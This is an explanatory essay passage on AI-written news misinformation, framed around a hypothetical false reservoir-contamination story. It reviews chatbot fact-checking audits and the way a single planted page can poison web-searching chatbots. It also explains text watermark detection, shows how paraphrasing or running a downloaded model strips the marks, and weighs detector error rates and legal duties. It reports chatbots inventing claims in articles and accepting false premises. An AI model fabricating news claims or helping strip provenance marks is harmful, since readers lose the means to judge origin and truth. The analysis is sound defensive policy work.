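Chatbots did better in a more recent test. In July 2026, researchers for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in only 12 of 180 answers, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which AI drafted and human editors revised. Most of the other answers were muddled. Meta AI, for example,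 repeated a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers and did not add a caution until the sixth paragraph.

Ordinary search engines did worse than the chatbots. In 18 of 120 searches, the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above the search results failed even more often, although Google's summaries mostly debunked the false stories, while Bing's mostly did not.

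Chatbots also make mistakes about true news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in February 2026. The best four scored above 90%, but accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points or more when they had to answer without options. When the question contained a subtle false premise, models that had scored 88% to 96% scored only 19% to 70%. More than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or none. Search tools find BBC reports easily, so chatbots would probably make more errors about a small town's news.

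That weakness is the most important one for the reservoir story. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) found that a single planted page appeared in 31% of chatbot answers on topics with little reliable coverage. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of those that none had. In the first hours, no fact-checker will have checked the reservoir story, and the operator's item may be the only page the platform's assistant can find.

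#### Precautions a developer can afford

Most of these audits test how chatbots answer questions, whereas the operator's chatbot was writing articles. The closest evidence on article writing is the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, which found an invented claim in 41 of 100 AI-written articles. A developer cannot eliminate invented claims, but it could make its chatbot decline to write a news report about contaminated water or an evacuation when it has no source for it. This would reduce the chatbot's usefulness far less than the general caution of 2024, when chatbots refused nearly a third of NewsGuard's questions.

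Developers already block some imitations of news brands. In a test that Notebookcheck reported in August 2026, ChatGPT recreated the branding of the German outlets Tagesschau, Bild and CORRECTIV for fake news graphics, but not that of the BBC or The New York Times. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but it could presumably protect other outlets' branding too.

### How a text watermark works

A developer can also make its model's output easier to recognise by watermarking it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would do. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which a secret rule uses the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, and the model chooses favoured ones more often than it otherwise would. A detector with the secret key can work out which tokens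 were favoured at each point and count how many the text contains. People who write without the key use favoured tokens only as often as chance would predict.

Suppose a text has 200 words and the rule favours half of the vocabulary each time. An unmarked text should contain about 100 favoured words, and the detector finds 130. It then calculates how surprising the excess is:

z = (130 - 100) / sqrt(200 x 0.5 x 0.5) = 4.2

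The denominator, about 7.1, is how much the count typically varies between unmarked texts. A score of 4.2 therefore means the count exceeds what chance predicts by 4.2 times that amount. Fewer than two in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

Suppose someone now paraphrases the text. The new words no longer follow the rule, and only 115 of the 200 are favoured, so z = (115 - 100) / 7.1 = 2.1. About two in 100 unmarked texts score at least that high by chance. Some trace of the watermark remains, but it is too weak to justify accusing anybody.

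Lowering the detection threshold would catch more paraphrased texts but also flag more innocent writers. A regulator might check 10,000 articles of this length, 9,000 written by people and 1,000 written by a watermarked chatbot and then paraphrased by somebody. Flagging every article with at least 115 favoured words would catch about half of the 1,000 but wrongly accuse about 180 people, so roughly one accusation in four would be false. Requiring a score of 4 would probably lead to no false accusations, but it would catch only about 30 of the 1,000.

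A watermark is also harder to detect in a short text. A 60-word item with the same 65% share of favoured words scores only 2.3, which helps explain why the EU's code exempts short texts. News is harder to watermark than most prose. Anthropic confirmed to Android Authority that its watermark is weaker in factual passages, where often only one word is correct. The model has no choice of words when it gives a reservoir's name or the date of a test.

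When Claude proofreads someone's text, only its corrections carry the watermark, so a reporter who asked it to fix her commas should rarely trigger a detector. Quotation poses a greater risk to honest writers, because a passage that Claude wrote can carry its watermark into another person's document. Campus Technology reports that Anthropic does not offer the watermark as definitive proof and warns against treating unmarked text as human-written.

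### How easily the marks disappear

Paraphrasing weakens real watermarks about as much as it does the one in the example. WaterPark, a large 2025 study, tested ten watermarking methods. Tamim and Khan (2026) report in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* that moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID, the Google method that Anthropic has adapted, from 99.8% to 49.8%. After ChatGPT rewrote the texts once, detection was below 30% for every method.

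Tamim and Khan's own results were worse. They generated 30 marked texts with each of three methods, and the detectors missed 70% to 83% of them before any edits. Paraphrasing the texts with a small model then removed 98% to 100% of the marks that the detectors had found. The test used small models and an open-source version of SynthID, not the one Google runs, and the 99.8% in WaterPark shows that detection can work much better on unedited text with good settings.

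False alarms were rarer than missed watermarks. Two of the three detectors flagged none of 237 paraphrased texts by people, but the SynthID detector flagged 5.4% of such texts. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a newer method and found that paraphrasing cut the detection rate to 34.9% on one model and 57.0% on another, with a false alarm rate of at most 1.1%. A positive result is therefore some evidence that AI generated a text, though its strength depends on the detector, and a negative result is very weak evidence that a person wrote it. The bottling firm could use a positive result against the operator, who has no reason to paraphrase his items, but the operator could not use a negative one to prove that a person wrote the story.

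Outsiders cannot easily check whether a developer has marked its text at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026), who did not have the secret key, ran a published test on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. The test found no watermark in any of ten configurations. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but he called the result inconclusive because the model had refused some versions of the prompt much more often than others, which broke a condition he had set beforehand. In a separate check, an unmarked model from another developer produced a pattern of about the same size, so the pattern alone would not prove a watermark. Anthropic plans to widen access to its detector, but only some organisations can use it now, so most journalists and researchers have to rely on the company's word that its text is marked.

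### Models that anyone can download

A text watermark usually comes from the software that picks each word, not from the model itself. A company that runs its chatbot on its own computers controls both. When a company publishes a model for download, users choose the software and can leave the watermark out. Desyatirikov ran the same downloadable model, Alibaba's Qwen, with a standard watermark, with an altered one and with none.

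Researchers have trained models to produce a watermark without special software, but a user can train a downloaded model further, which may gradually remove the watermark. The user also wouldn't need the best model available, since even GPT-3, from 2020, could mislead readers.

An operator who builds a news-writing tool on a downloadable model probably still has to mark its output under the EU's rules. In practice he can evade this duty, because nothing in an unmarked text identifies the model that wrote it and no company sees his requests. Unlike the company behind a hosted chatbot, the model's developer can't correct a falsehood or cut off a customer after a complaint.

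### What a platform can see

Platforms receive the files that developers mark, so they could turn the hidden marks into visible labels. In October 2025 The Washington Post tested eight platforms by uploading an AI-made video that contained provenance data, a record of its origin. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-made, and it did so in the description. The test used only one video, but it suggests that platforms don't reliably label AI content as promised, even though most of the large platforms that Gao and colleagues studied had rules on such content.

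Platforms could easily meet a duty to label marked files, because their software only has to read and keep the metadata. Text is much harder to label because it loses its metadata when pasted. To read text watermarks, a platform would need access to each developer's detector. Companies could reduce the number of detectors needed by sharing a method, and OpenAI partnered with Google in May 2026 to use SynthID, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

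Without a watermark, a platform has to rely on software that guesses from the writing style whether a text is AI-generated. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) sets nine such detectors to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, then tests them on altered human texts. Three detectors flagged between 14% and 20% of paraphrased human texts, and one flagged 98% of human texts containing invisible characters. Some of these errors are debatable, because text paraphrased by software is partly machine-written, but a poster whose ideas were all her own would still resent the label.

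Pangram, the commercial detector used in the newspaper audit, has a much lower error rate of 0.08% on ordinary human texts. It would still wrongly flag about 800 of every million human posts, and a detector with a 1% error rate would flag 10,000. Those error rates may be acceptable for deciding which accounts to look at more closely, but not for removing posts.

A platform has better evidence of carelessness than a story's wording. It can see that an unfamiliar site publishes 200 stories a day, and can limit how fast the site's alarming stories spread until someone has looked at one. It can also correct its own assistant easily. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches on which Bing's summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing summaries. A platform that receives a clean laboratory report could, within hours, stop producing summaries for questions about the reservoir, without deciding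 whether to delete anyone's post.

### What review catches, and what it costs

An editor who phones the people in a story can catch invented quotes and wrong figures. If review cut the error rate of AI articles from 41 in 100 to the five in 100 that Russell and colleagues found in human-written ones, there would be 36 fewer faulty articles in every 100. Nobody has measured the effect of review directly, and real reviews may catch fewer.

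Review is expensive for a site like the operator's. If a check takes ten minutes and an editor costs $24 an hour, each item costs $4 to review. Checking 200 items a day would take more than 33 hours and cost $800, probably more than the site earns. A small newsroom that drafts ten items a day with AI would spend 100 minutes and $40, a significant but manageable expense for a local paper.

A narrower duty would cost much less. If two of the operator's 200 daily items reported an immediate danger to the public, checking them would take 20 minutes and cost $8. If one in 10,000 such items caused a $100,000 loss when unchecked, the expected loss would be $10 an item, against $4 for a check. On these figures, least-cost reasoning supports a duty to check warnings about water, medicines or evacuations, but not necessarily every match report.

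The publisher can also record who checked what, which takes a minute and gives it evidence to use in claiming the EU's exemption from labelling. Showing which sentences AI wrote is harder, for the reason Schmitt and colleagues gave about mixed texts. A rule based on who reviewed an article is therefore easier to follow than one based on how much of it a person wrote.

### What an ordinary reader can check

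A resident who sees the reservoir story can call the water company or check its website. If that fails, she can ask a chatbot, which will usually do better than a page of search results. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, advises asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and try again, because the second answer is usually better. "Is the water contaminated?" is probably a safer question than "Why is the water contaminated?", which could lead the chatbot to accept a false premise.

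Chatbots are less helpful with pictures. When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven of them to verify ten photographs by professional photojournalists, they often gave wrong answers, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes Google's image search failing to recognise at least ten video clips as misleading. A fact check does not always solve the problem. In 2026 Full Fact found chatbots giving users misinformation about false claims both before and after it had written about them.

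An ordinary reader also can't tell whether AI wrote the item, even if it has a watermark. If a story about contaminated water is false, she loses almost nothing by waiting to share it, but if it is true, her neighbours drink the water while she waits. A legal duty to verify before sharing would therefore prevent some accurate warnings, and it would apply to people who have no quick way to test water.

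### Duties the parties can and cannot meet

| Party | Could do today | Cannot do reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Mark longer texts from its own chatbot; refuse to write unsourced emergency reports; stop repeating a falsehood after a complaint | Prevent every false statement; make a text mark survive rewriting |
| Platform | Keep and display marks in uploaded files; withdraw its assistant's answer on a disputed topic; slow alarming items from unfamiliar sites | Recognise AI text from its wording; judge whether a local story is true |
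| Publisher | Confirm alarming claims with a source; record who checked them | Notice everything that an AI tool left out |
| Speaker | Look for an official source; correct a post after learning that it is false | Tell whether AI wrote a story |

Most of the laws require measures listed in the middle column, but some go further. China requires platforms to look for traces of AI generation in posts that arrive without metadata. No detector reliably identifies AI-generated text, so a platform must either miss many AI articles or label some human ones as suspect. South Korea and Brazil expect platforms to act on complaints about content whose truth they often cannot establish, and India's three-hour limit leaves platforms almost no time to check.

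The EU requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible, so a developer can comply by using a text watermark that one paraphrase removes. California's law covers images, video and sound, and calls for hidden disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Metadata that a platform can drop on upload does not meet that description, so developers have to rely on watermarks inside the picture or sound.

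The operator who runs a downloaded model could mark his output with free software. But if he ignores the duty to do so, an inspector who reads the reservoir story will find nothing in it to show that he was required to mark it.
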